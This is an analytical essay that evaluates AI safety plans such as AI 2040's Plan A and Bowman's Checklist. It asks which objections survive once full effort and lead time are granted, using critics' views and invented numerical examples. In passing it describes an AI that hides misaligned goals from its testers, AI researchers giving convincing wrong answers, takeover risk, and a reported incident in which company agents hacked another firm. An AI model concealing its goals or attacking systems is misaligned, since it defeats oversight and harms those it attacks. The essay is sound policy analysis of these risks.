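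Extra effort can do harm if it produces false confidence. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that a smart AI with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. A diligent company could then test such an AI for two years, find nothing, and give it powers that a sloppier company would have withheld because it knew it had barely looked. Full effort includes competence, so the diligent company should at least discount results that a deceptive AI could produce. But it can't easily correct for a flaw in its tests that nobody has thought of.

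More time may also be bad for reasons unrelated to AI. Astral Codex Ten lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failing politics among the dangers that keep accumulating while people wait for advanced AI, which might help with them. Given these dangers, the post argues that a delay of decades would be justified but a delay of centuries would not. If success means only avoiding catastrophe from AI, these dangers don't affect the ceiling, but they do affect whether the plan is worth adopting.

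Comparing companies that try fully with those that don't can mislead, because companies may try hardest when the danger is most obvious. If full effort usually follows a frightening accident, the companies making it will tend to face the hardest alignment problems, and they may fail more often than the others even though their effort helped every one of them. To get a ceiling, the reviewer has to ask how the same company, facing the same technical problem, would do with more effort and more time.

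### Advice may assume that somebody takes it

When Kokotajlo discussed AI 2040 on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, he said that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, joked that he loved this assumption and wished everyone could assume their policy ideas would be adopted. Kokotajlo replied that the scenario is a way to present the recommendations.

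The defence is sound within limits. When a doctor advises a smoker to quit, the smoker's past failures don't make the doctor wrong about what quitting would achieve. Kokotajlo told Axios, in a remark Zvi quotes, that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. Few philosophers would object to telling people what following through would achieve, though they disagree about what people ought to do when they won't follow through.

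Kokotajlo also claims that the assumption allows a stricter test of the plan, scenario scrutiny, in which someone tries to write out step by step what would follow from it. He thinks many ambitious plans for AI fail this test. For instance, someone who calls for many nations to develop AGI democratically may find, when trying to write the scenario, that the proposal contains little beyond approval of democracy.

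A proposal can also turn out to miss the main problem. The AI Futures Project uses its earlier scenario, AI 2027, to test the idea of making AI developers legally liable for harm. In the scenario, an American company is using an AI that makes its research fifty times faster and that may be misaligned, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but stopping would give up its lead. If Congress had passed a strict liability law the year before, the company would still face the same choice, and it is hard to see how the law would resolve it. The project allows that liability might help as part of a larger package or in a different scenario. For a different scenario, it suggests asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change the expected course of events to make the policy matter.

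Scenario scrutiny means assuming that a government adopts the policy and then questioning everything else, including how other parties respond. The AI Futures Project tests a scenario by asking whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, countries that sign an agreement to slow down will probably look for ways out of it. One reader objected that governments often don't act in their interests, citing President Trump's tariffs. A member of the project replied that if a plan works only when a major actor goes against its incentives, that counts against the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. The planner can still argue that the actor probably will behave irrationally in the way the plan requires.

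Friedman thinks Plan A fails this kind of test. A scenario meant to stress-test a policy, he writes, "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He also thinks the plan has no single audience that could take the advice. A president would have to deal with private companies, Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the states, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. Unlike the doctor's advice to one smoker, advice to "America" goes to many people, some of whom want the others to fail, so a plan that assumes they will all cooperate has assumed part of the solution.

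I think this limits the argument without defeating it, to judge by a regret that Kokotajlo mentioned in the same interview.

In AI 2040, almost nothing important happens until America and China reach their agreement. Kokotajlo now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, partly because China would be more likely to agree to rules that America had already begun to apply to itself. The team had worked out the inspections and chip counts in great detail, but the weakness was in the political steps, which they had largely taken for granted.

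Kokotajlo's favourite precedent for testing plans against scenarios contains a similar warning. He told Lawfare that Japanese commanders rehearsed their plan in war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and used it to wreck the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know, and won the battle. Kokotajlo would like AI policy to have war games too, with somebody whose job is to break the plan.

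Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, distrusts the scenario format. He argues that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that coherence was very difficult to achieve, because ideas the team liked kept turning out to conflict with other parts of the plan. It concedes that the scenario blurs what the team expects with what it recommends, and says the team wishes it had done better. The AI Futures Project had already warned that people tend to rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail. Readers of AI 2040 spend hours imagining a wise American government, so they may come to think one is more likely than the team does.

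The recommendation argument also requires fair comparisons. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo means Plan A as a floor, so when a politician proposes something else, people should ask whether it leads to an outcome as good. But the politician's proposal will look poor if the reviewer assumes a wise government for Plan A and an ordinary one for the proposal. Critics of Plan A can make the same mistake in reverse. Zvi accuses the writer Ramez Naam of comparing Plan A, with all its costs, to a world that develops AI at full speed without anything going seriously wrong.

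### Calling a plan impossible

Zvi's list of common complaints about Plan A starts with the objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it. He gives both the same answer: "Not with that attitude. If true, get cracking on figuring out an alternative." He also thinks some opponents of any slowdown call it impossible so that people will believe it.

The belief that nobody will adopt a plan could be self-fulfilling. If legislators think an agreement with China is out of the question, they won't fund the technology to verify one, which makes an agreement much harder to reach. Similarly, a reviewer who rejects Plan A because nobody will adopt it makes its adoption slightly less likely.

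Zvi's main precedent is Covid. In January 2020 hardly anybody would have predicted lockdowns lasting months or trillions of dollars in payments to the public, and he thinks better planning that winter would have been extremely valuable, even though most people were dismissing the idea. He adds that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed. These cases show that political limits can shift quickly. They don't show that anybody's attitude shifted them, since the virus was the main cause in 2020, and people seldom remember the proposals that looked impossible and stayed that way. They better support the narrower advice in Astral Codex Ten to have a plausible plan ready when a crisis comes.

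Recent events can be read either way. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, racing, from 30 to 20 percent. Lawfare's interviewer linked the change to the incident in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which would make the cause an event rather than a change in attitude. But Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about a thousand employees of AI companies called for governments to be able to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then broadly endorsed the petition. This is closer to Zvi's point, because a company can more easily support a slowdown once its staff have said openly that they want one.

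Zvi's answer, "not with that attitude", could defend any plan. Someone who proposed that every AI company in the world voluntarily shut down next Tuesday could give the same answer to a critic who said they would never do it. To separate Plan A from that proposal, Plan A's defenders have to show that disbelief is one of the main obstacles, and that the plan would become feasible if enough people stopped disbelieving. They can make that case for verification technology. It is much harder to make for a Chinese leadership that, as Friedman suggests, might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under its own control.

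The argument also covers only part of the best-case assumption. Effort depends a good deal on what people believe is possible. Lead time depends on it less, since a rival has the same chips and engineers whatever people believe, though governments that think an agreement is possible may be able to create time by negotiating one. Optimism about politics doesn't affect whether an alignment method works.

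Zvi accepts some of this. He allows in the second half of his answer that the critic may be right, in which case the critic should help find another plan. He also says that a good plan avoids relying on too many strokes of luck, and he doesn't endorse Plan A as written. Optimism can also do harm if it draws people away from preparing for the other courses. Even after raising his estimate, Kokotajlo thought there was an 82 percent chance that the world would not follow Plan A.

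## Which objections still count once the assumption is granted?

Kokotajlo's 82 percent is a reason for pessimism about the world, but it doesn't show a flaw in Plan A. A reviewer can test whether an objection counts against a plan by supposing that the actor does everything the plan asks, in the time it asks for, and checking whether the critic would still expect failure or harm.

Objections that a company won't follow the plan no longer count, because the reviewer has assumed that it will. For example, a critic can't object that the company will skip its tests to ship a product.

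Other objections still count because following the plan perfectly wouldn't resolve them. The tests might not catch a deceptive AI, or the plan might end with a few people holding dangerous power. The plan might also ask for too little, such as security that a determined government could break.

A critic can also restate an objection so that it still counts. Once the reviewer has granted lead time, the critic can't object that rivals will catch up, but can object that the work needs a longer lead than the plan provides. For example, the plan may allow six months for work that takes two years. The dispute is then about how long alignment research takes.

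Finally, a critic can attack the assumption itself by arguing that no developer who was fully trying would follow the plan, which would make the assumption incoherent.

The reviewer should grant that the developer takes certain actions, but not that those actions succeed. *The Checklist* includes solving alignment among its goals, so the reviewer should grant only that the company works on alignment as hard and as well as it can.

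The reviewer also has to know whose effort the plan assumes. Plan A assumes full effort only from America, so objections about China still count. The reviewer also can't grant the plan a decade, because Plan A gets that decade through an agreement with China, and granting it would mean assuming that much of the plan works.

### Ten objections to Plan A

Zvi lists ten common objections to Plan A, in his own words rather than the critics'. Only the first drops out completely.

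| Objection | Result of the test | What a critic can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. America would never do it | Drops out | Nothing against the plan itself |
| 2. China would never do it | Changes form | The plan offers China too little |
| 3. The plan pays too little attention to the race, or too much | Changes form | Somebody could win by breaking the agreement |
| 4. The plan is too fast, or too slow | Changes form if too fast; stands if too slow | Alignment takes longer than the agreement lasts; or the delay costs more than it saves |
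| 5. Markets will take care of alignment | Stands | The plan is costly and unnecessary |
| 6. The costs and controls are unacceptable | Stands | The controls do harm even when they work |
| 7. The plan still wouldn't work | Stands | The research would reach wrong answers |
| 8. The economic forecasts are too optimistic | Mostly drops out | Lower growth gives China less reason to sign |
| 9. The scenario mixes forecasts with hopes | Attacks the assumption | Nobody can tell what the reviewer should grant |
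| 10. Too many unlikely things have to happen | Depends on what has to happen | Effort can't make alignment easier than it is |

The objection that China might refuse still counts, because the assumption grants that America is fully trying but not that China is. The critic Yishan thinks China might accept an AI agreement that made it America's equal, but not one that enshrined American superiority. Zvi concedes that if this is right, there is probably no deal both countries would accept, however wise and cooperative the American government is. Another critic, Kyle Corbitt, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially when part of the attraction is that America could easily attack them there. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out, but the plan still has to give Canadians a reason to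 agree.

The race objection still counts because someone might cheat on the agreement. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, this danger would grow even while everyone complied, because more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and software for a dangerously fast intelligence explosion during the 2030s. A project that broke the agreement could use all the banned software techniques almost at once, and might have superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared this would be tempted to cheat first. Destroying the new data centres, as Plan A proposes if the agreement fails, would remove chips, but people would still know the techniques. The opposite complaint, that Plan A overemphasises a race with China, is mostly about presentation.

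Critics who find Plan A too fast doubt that its lead time is long enough. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he isn't sure a decade would be enough, and that it probably wouldn't be if humans did all the research themselves. Critics who find the plan too slow may agree that it would work but still think the delay isn't worth it.

Even a plan that is carried out well may be unnecessary. If companies would align their AI anyway because customers want reliable products, Plan A has large downsides and little benefit. The same is true if superintelligence is many decades away, which Zvi treats separately as the loudest objection. He rejects both premises, but says anyone who accepts them should oppose the plan. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether superintelligence is near. He suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of triggers,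 such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Zvi likes this in theory, but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone should expect people to honour it. The first objection on his list raises the same doubt about Plan A.

Ramez Naam's objection to Plan A's controls still counts. He accepts that the plan is well meant, but thinks the controls violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US constitution, which protect free speech and limit searches. If the controls are harmful, a government that tried harder would do more harm, because it would enforce them more thoroughly.

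Most of Plan A doesn't depend on its economic forecasts, in which growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33. Zvi thinks the forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan survives without them. With slower growth, the government would have less money to share with the public, and Americans might tire of the slowdown, but the reviewer has already granted that America would persist.

The complaint about mixing forecasts with hopes affects the test itself. The reviewer should grant that America takes the recommended actions, but not that all the expected results follow. For example, America can fund research on AI forecasters, but trying hard doesn't guarantee that they become as reliable as they are in the scenario.

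The same distinction helps with the objection that too many unlikely things have to happen. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had this reaction when he first read the scenario and concluded that it was unrealistic. He now thinks he should have concluded that the problem is really hard. Some of the unlikely events are American decisions, which the reviewer has granted, but others aren't decisions. A critic called Topynate points out that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to need it and easy enough for people to finish before the agreement unravels. America might make the agreement last longer by trying harder, but it can't choose how difficult alignment is.

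### Wrong answers about alignment

Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, but doubts it would work. He expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should go on to build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it.

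His doubt about whether people would listen is a doubt about effort. Governments that were fully trying would be candid about bad results and stop. Plan A allows for this, since the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. So this part of the objection no longer counts, at least for America.

Soares's prediction about wrong answers still counts, because it is about what competent, well-meaning researchers would believe. He predicts that they would fail to reach the right answer, not that they would reach it and ignore it.

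More time helps only with mistakes that somebody eventually notices. Kokotajlo accepts that people can't simply test for a large category of catastrophic errors. He hopes that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years if they were in fact aligned. Soares could agree with all of that and still expect failure. If the AI researchers aren't aligned, or are aligned but share our confusions, they could produce convincing wrong answers very quickly. The disagreement is then about the first step, when people have to decide whether to trust AI researchers whose work they can't fully check.

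*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that other plans allow a few months at most for trying out alignment strategies and making mistakes, while Plan A allows ten years. Plan A would also make public nearly everything about how companies train their AI, so that academics and independent researchers could look for errors. This is a good answer to mistakes that outsiders would catch, but a weaker one if the whole field makes the same mistake, or if an AI hides its goals from outsiders as effectively as from its makers.

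Soares also thinks Plan A could help even if it fails. It might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, the full shutdown, which he thinks has a chance of working. He can imagine this happening if humanity is especially competent and lucky.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Plan A's alignment research succeeds 30 percent of the time, fails visibly 35 percent of the time, and fails unnoticed 35 percent of the time. Suppose also that a shutdown after a visible failure prevents catastrophe 60 percent of the time. If governments always act on the evidence, the world avoids catastrophe 51 percent of the time (30 percent from successful research and 21 from shutdowns). If they act on it only one time in five, that falls to about 34 percent. Full effort by governments therefore adds about 17 percentage points, but it doesn't help when the research fails and nobody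 notices.

### Plan A or a shutdown

Someone who agrees with Soares may wonder why the world should start with Plan A at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, describe a more direct route in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt advances in dangerous AI capabilities until development could go ahead without risks such as human extinction, but would still let people use today's safe applications.

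Plan A is sympathetic to a shutdown but doesn't recommend one. Zvi reports two main reasons: it would be hard to get governments and the public to support a shutdown, and the agreement would be unstable over time. On this view, people need to see continued progress, and some sort of dividend from it, for the agreement to last.

If a reviewer assumes America would be wise and determined in carrying out Plan A, the same assumption applies to Plan S, the shutdown. The difficulty of winning support then no longer counts as an objection, and neither does the worry that American voters would lose patience. The shutdown could still be unstable, because other countries might cheat, and its collapse after many years could be very dangerous. The assumption removes more objections to Plan S than to Plan A, because a shutdown requires more of governments.

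Plan A gives another reason for not pausing earlier, one that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness. It argues that pausing at a low level of capability slows safety research, because people learn more from studying more capable systems. It therefore recommends that companies keep going until AI is about as capable as people can still control, and pause there. Maxwell Tabarrok, who opposes slowing down, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anybody about making Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that it doesn't recommend an early pause. Tabarrok's question is harder for supporters of a shutdown, who have to say what people would do with the extra time.

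One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested making people more intelligent and leaving the decisions about superintelligence to them. A member of the team replied that this was only one of several ways in which the world could become better prepared. More intelligent people might also race to superintelligence faster. The team member thought a large increase in the whole population's intelligence was very unlikely even 60 years from now. If that is right, a long shutdown mostly gives ordinary people time to do research on less capable AI, which is worth much less than the reader hoped.

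Another reader also thought Plan A asked for too little, because it limits what people do with huge collections of chips but publishes the research ideas. Somebody might then publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal restrictions on spreading advances in AI research. A defender of Plan A replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to something stricter if the political will appeared. Another participant asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments had the efficient method. Each could then run it without the other knowing. The stricter plan would slow the research, but the reader conceded that the situation would still be very bad once the method existed.

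### Faults in *The Checklist*

Greenblatt's comments on *The Checklist* include both faults in the plan and doubts about the company.

Greenblatt's main concern is security. Once AI makes the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive, he thinks it crucial that even the best-resourced state attackers can't steal that AI. Bowman's standard for the first AI at about the human level is to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. Bowman also says the company will need to withstand top-priority attacks by the most advanced states during the second stage, so the disagreement is partly about timing. But the timing is part of the plan, and a company that met the first standard on schedule could still lose its most valuable model to a foreign government before it met the higher one.

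A careless reviewer might assume that the lead is secure and so dismiss the objection that rivals could steal the model. But theft is one of the main ways to lose a lead, and the plan makes the company responsible for preventing it. The reviewer can assume that rivals start well behind, but not that they will fail to steal the model.

Greenblatt also questioned where the plan ends. As he understood it, the company would solve alignment perfectly and then hand over to the government. He complained that Bowman hadn't named any concrete research bets likely to achieve this, and he feared that the government would then build wildly superhuman AI as fast as it could. He would prefer to stop at AI just capable enough to replace the best human experts, and trustworthy enough for people to defer to on difficult questions where they can't check its answers. There should then be more than three years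 before anybody needed much smarter AI. This is also a fault in the plan, because a company could complete every item on the list and still not know whether the outcome was safe.

Greenblatt's doubts about Anthropic's board are harder to classify. Bowman relied on the board for an independent perspective on the most important safety decisions, such as whether to release a new frontier model. Greenblatt didn't think it provided one, because he expected the company's leaders to control the board in practice by convincing it to defer to experts who agreed with them.

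If the worry is that the leaders will put profit first and the board will let them, it is a doubt about the company and no longer counts once we assume the developer is fully trying. But leaders who are fully trying still make honest mistakes, and a board can catch those. A board that takes its expert advice from the people it oversees will probably miss what they miss. Greenblatt wanted members with well-developed views of their own on AI safety, ideally a majority of the board. *The Checklist* could have asked for that, so the omission is a fault in the plan.

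Bowman himself didn't want Anthropic's safety policy to depend on good intentions. He proposed a "LeCun Test", apparently named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long dismissed AI safety concerns. In the test, another developer adopts the policy and puts somebody in charge who thinks those concerns are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail very visibly. That standard is stricter than one that assumes full effort, and under it even Greenblatt's doubts about the leaders' motives count against the plan.

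### Objections to the aims

A plan can achieve its authors' goals and still do harm by someone else's standards. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) separates reasons to think Plan A would fail to achieve its authors' goals from reasons to think it would destroy things the essay's writer cares about.

One of the writer's objections is that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning after release. Chinese regulators think it's fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. The writer thinks a real agreement should leave less room for this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute rules are meant to do. Without such rules, the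 two countries have few other ways to settle a dispute before they start destroying each other's data centres.

The writer also doubts that the threat of destruction would work as it does with nuclear weapons. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it, but the warning that somebody was about to build dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. A government might also destroy the data centres for another reason, such as that its own economy depended on them less than its rival's did.

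These objections accept the plan's aims, and they still count once the assumption is granted. However hard America tries, it has to reach decisions with a country that the plan doesn't assume will act in good faith. Replying for the AI Futures Project, a co-author said the team had debated how much structure to impose and thought its choice was best, though it would welcome a better proposal. Even the loose arrangement may improve on the present situation, but the reply doesn't answer the objection that governments would hesitate to sign, or that bargaining between two powerful countries may not produce wise decisions.

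The writer's doubts about China also still count once the assumption is granted. America may be only about eight months ahead in AI, while China leads in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and much else. Even if eight months were enough for America to dominate the world, Chinese leaders might not see it coming. The author conceded that this would significantly undermine the argument that China would want a deal, but added that a country that saw its lead shrinking would want a deal more. An American government that felt less secure might be easier to persuade.

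The objection about surveillance comes from the writer's own values. Plan A would give governments physical access to most of what people do with AI, at a time when nearly all business and politics would run on it. Zero data retention, under which companies don't store what customers ask, would protect some of this use. According to the writer, fully protected use would be capped at the equivalent of a hundred thousand H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) worldwide, and unprotected use at the equivalent of a hundred billion, a cap a million times higher.

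The part of this objection about governments abandoning the privacy rules still counts once the assumption is granted. The reviewer can reply that America has promised to follow the plan. But Plan A has elaborate arrangements to keep countries from breaking the agreement about chips, and the writer found nothing comparable for privacy. Anyone who expects governments to cheat on chips should expect them to cheat on privacy too.

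The author who replied said that the team cared a great deal about preventing the concentration of power, and that Plan A would still work well enough with much more private use and without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to run. If so, those changes could meet much of the objection. The author also argued that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. That could be a reason to choose Plan A over those plans. But neither that argument nor making the plan work better would satisfy someone who thinks that no government should have this much access to people's lives for any purpose.

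### Would a developer that was fully trying build it at all?

Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo compares even Plan A to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", though he thinks every alternative is worse. A developer that cared enough about safety, and had no rival close behind, would presumably refuse to follow a plan this dangerous. If so, no developer could meet the best-case assumption, which requires it to be fully trying, have plenty of time and still follow the plan.

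If a developer really can't be fully trying and also have lead time, the chance that the assumption holds, P(B), is zero. The conditional verdict P(S|B) is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by P(B). If the assumption is merely improbable, the reviewer can still ask what would happen if a company were fully trying, even if there is only one chance in a thousand that it is.

Whether the assumption is inconsistent depends on why the plan takes its risks. Under Plan C, the leading company is at most a year ahead. If it stopped building for good, it would use up its lead and leave superintelligence to a less careful rival. The assumption is consistent in this case, because a company trying as hard as it can to prevent catastrophe could still decide to go ahead. It may have enough time to carry out its plan but not enough to wait for a better one.

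Accepting some risk can also be consistent with full effort when there is no rival, if waiting would cause serious harm. Full effort means being willing to give up a lot for safety, but other things still matter. A government might accept some risk from AI because it expects AI to prevent pandemics or wars. The reviewer would then have to ask whether the risk is worth it, which is a real disagreement about values but doesn't make the plan contradictory. A plan can also consistently say to stop if the results are bad. A government that kept Plan A's pause going for 50 years because alignment remained unsolved would be following Plan A.

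The assumption becomes inconsistent if it removes the time pressure that is a plan's only reason for taking risks. Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends trial and error partly because a thorough understanding of alignment could take many years. If a reviewer grants all those years, Bowman's reasoning favours getting that understanding first. A developer with that much time wouldn't choose this plan, so the reviewer should grant only as much time as would still give a developer reason to choose it.

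Full effort can conflict with a plan in the same way. Bowman's security standard stops short of measures that would heavily disrupt Anthropic's research and products. A company that would accept any amount of disruption would aim higher, and might have to delay building its most capable AI until better security existed. The reviewer then has to choose between asking whether *The Checklist* would work if a competent company followed it and asking what a company devoted to safety would do, which may be a different plan.

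Greenblatt's comments suggest that a devoted company might follow *The Checklist* until Bowman's last stage and then stop. He thinks developers should plan not to build AI much smarter than the best human experts, and should help the US government prevent anybody else from building it. One person objected that the government would be neither able nor willing to enforce this around the world. If so, stopping might only let somebody else build it first, and even a devoted company would have a reason to prepare for the last stage.

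Even a developer that cares a great deal about the risk would have to decide what to do if it couldn't meet a reasonable standard of safety. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic should plan seriously for situations in which it would have to destroy itself as a company, be ready to go ahead with a fallback that doesn't meet such a standard, or both. His example of a reasonable standard is a total risk of takeover below 1 percent. He leaned towards thinking that self-destruction would be a bad idea even when a company couldn't meet such a standard.

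A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raised a similar problem about power. The commenter argued that for any plan that avoids catastrophe without concentrating power, there is a similar plan that also puts the people carrying it out in charge, and they would always do better to choose that one. Plan A without its privacy rules is an example. The best-case assumption is still consistent, because a government could care only about preventing AI takeover and be equally content with either version. But effort on safety is not enough to reach Plan A's ending, in which many countries and companies share power. The reviewer also has to make the large assumption that the people carrying out the plan would choose not to take power for themselves. A defender of Plan A replied that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would still be far better than a single dictator.

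When assuming full effort conflicts with a plan, a reviewer can sometimes still use the test by assuming only that somebody performs each step well, without assuming anything about their motives. This works for steps that require little judgement, such as counting chips or testing a model for a known fault. It doesn't work for the handoff in Plan C, which the company makes when its AI systems look trustworthy enough, because somebody has to decide what counts as enough. A reviewer can't predict that decision without assuming something about what that person wants.

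## How much does the verdict depend on the lead time and effort granted?

A reviewer who grants a developer lead time has to choose how much, because the amount can determine whether a plan is sound. If a plan needs five months of safety work, a company with a two-year lead can make several mistakes and still finish in time, while a company with a two-month lead can't finish in time even if it makes none.

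The reviewer also has to set a specific amount of lead time before judging the plan. If "adequate" lead time means however much the plan needs, then a reviewer who grants it is almost assuming success, and the plan can fail only if no amount of time would be enough.

### The success curve

Imagine a graph with the lead time a developer spends on safety along the bottom, and the plan's chance of success, given full effort, up the side. In an online debate with supporters of a full shutdown, one defender of Plan A said that this curve is what matters. A plan's required lead is the shortest lead with which it could work, so each point on the curve gives the chance that the required lead is no longer than the lead granted. A curve might look like this, with invented numbers:

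| Lead spent on safety | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| None | 25 percent |
| 6 months | 45 percent |
| 2 years | 70 percent |
| 10 years | 85 percent |

On this curve, there is a 25 percent chance that alignment is easy enough to need no lead, and a 15 percent chance that even ten years would be too short. Two reviewers who both accept it would still report verdicts 40 percentage points apart if one granted ten years of lead and the other granted six months.

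People can also agree about a plan's chances with a short lead but disagree about its chances with a long one. Two reviewers might both give a plan a 30 percent chance of working with a three-month lead, but with a ten-year lead, one might give it 35 percent and the other 85 percent. They would largely agree about Plan C, which assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months, but disagree sharply about Plan A.

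The defender of Plan A thinks the chance of success rises substantially between no lead and a lead of years or decades. On this view, only someone who believes very strongly that current alignment plans are doomed should give up Plan A. Kokotajlo must also think that lead time matters a lot, since he argues in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time. Many supporters of a shutdown think that any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust, so they expect the chance of success to stay low however long Plan A lasts. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can agree that a longer lead would change little, but because they think the chance of success is already high without one.

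The defender reported that colleagues were trying to survey the thinkers they most respected about this curve, but no results appear to have been published. The survey would have to specify what happens during the extra years, because ten years of studying capable AI under Plan A may not be worth the same as ten years of a shutdown. It would also help to ask separately how likely the extra time is to last. The defender's group had run several war games of an agreement like Plan A, and the agreement often broke down.

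Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk, from 7 percent under his Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E, are the closest thing to published figures on how risk varies with lead time and effort. His better plans have leads of about ten years, one to three years, or two to nine months. But political will falls along with the lead, so the 68-point difference combines the effects of time and effort. The estimates therefore don't show what a company with Plan A's determination would achieve in six months.

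### Working out a required lead

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plan needs 12 months of safety research at the speed at which people work unaided. With AI help the research goes three times as fast, so it takes four months. The company wants to keep one more month in reserve for the period after the handoff, which makes its required lead five months. If AI only doubles the speed, the research takes six months and the required lead is seven. In general,

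required lead = (research needed ÷ speed-up) + reserve

A company that is six months ahead would therefore succeed with the threefold speed-up and run out of time with the twofold one.

This assumes that all the research is equally easy to speed up. Suppose instead that three of the 12 months go on work that AI can't speed up, such as watching how a system behaves over a long period. A threefold speed-up then cuts the other nine months to three, and the required lead is seven months instead of five. A tenfold speed-up cuts the lead to about 4.9 months, but no speed-up could cut it below four. Plan C expects human understanding to become such a limit, because a company with smarter AI would have to hold its research back until people understood enough to know that it was correct.

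The amount of research needed is the least known of these inputs. The company can choose its reserve, and it can measure the speed-up on work whose results it can check. But nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so there is no finished project to base an estimate on. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to produce one by comparing alignment with other hard problems. It estimates how much work has gone into alignment and how far researchers have got, then compares this with the progress made on the other problems after a similar effort. Its writer is pessimistic about finishing in time, but that conclusion also depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. A reviewer who grants more time could therefore accept the estimate of the work and reject the conclusion.

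If the research could take anywhere from six to 60 months unaided, a company with a threefold speed-up and one month in reserve needs a lead of between three and 21 months. If the research is known to take 12 months unaided but the speed-up could be anywhere from twofold to fivefold, the required lead, with the same reserve, ranges only from 3.4 to seven months. The company may also misjudge the speed-up even after measuring it, because it may count convincing wrong answers as progress.

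### Two forecasts for Magma

Soon after Karnofsky described Magma, the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author, Charlotte, estimated its chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects. They accepted Karnofsky's setup, in which Magma has six months to two years of lead time. Lifland put the chance at 25 percent and Charlotte at 56 percent. After a few months of full-time thought, they said, Lifland's estimate might end up between 10 and 50 percent and Charlotte's between 42 and 78 percent.

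Lifland added up the ways in which Magma might succeed. He was more than 95 percent confident that it would eventually have to build AI whose values people could trust with the whole future. He gave a 10 percent chance to some theoretical insight that nobody had foreseen, and 5 percent to each of three more specific routes:

- Magma works out something like a basic theory of how agents reason and pursue goals.
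- A patchwork of known techniques, which feels unprincipled, turns out to be enough.
- AI helps people understand a model's inner workings well enough to point the model at human values.

He thought Magma might extend the safe period by up to a few years, in which AI could do the equivalent of thousands or even millions of person-years of alignment research. His estimate was still only 25 percent. If success depends mostly on an insight, as he thought, months of research may be a poor guide to how much lead time is needed.

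Charlotte assumed, for simplicity, that AI which tries to do what people intend would be enough to avoid extinction. She thought there was a 10 to 60 percent chance of getting such AI without months of special work. If that work was needed, Magma's chance of success depended on whether it had advanced AI assistants, which she put at 50 percent. With them, its chance was 50 to 90 percent, and without them 10 percent. Her model combined these ranges into an overall 56 percent chance of success. Using the midpoint of each range gives about 61 percent, of which 35 points come from cases where alignment needs no special work. Granting Magma more time or effort would make little difference in those cases.

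They also doubted that a lead like Magma's was plausible. If the leading companies cooperated, they might have more than two years. Competing companies would probably spy on one another, and the lead might be under six months. Karnofsky's range might then be one of the less likely ones, and a verdict based on it would be of limited use if the lead were longer or shorter.

Both forecasters then estimated how much effort matters. They wanted to know the effect of doubling the work done to reduce AI risk, but they found it easier to imagine losing half of the people doing it, weighted by talent. They asked what share of the chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be lost. For example, if the risk rose from 20 to 25 percent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 80 to 75 percent, a loss of 6.25 percent. Lifland estimated a loss of 3 percent, with a range of 0.5 to 10, and Charlotte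 estimated 0.4 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 2.

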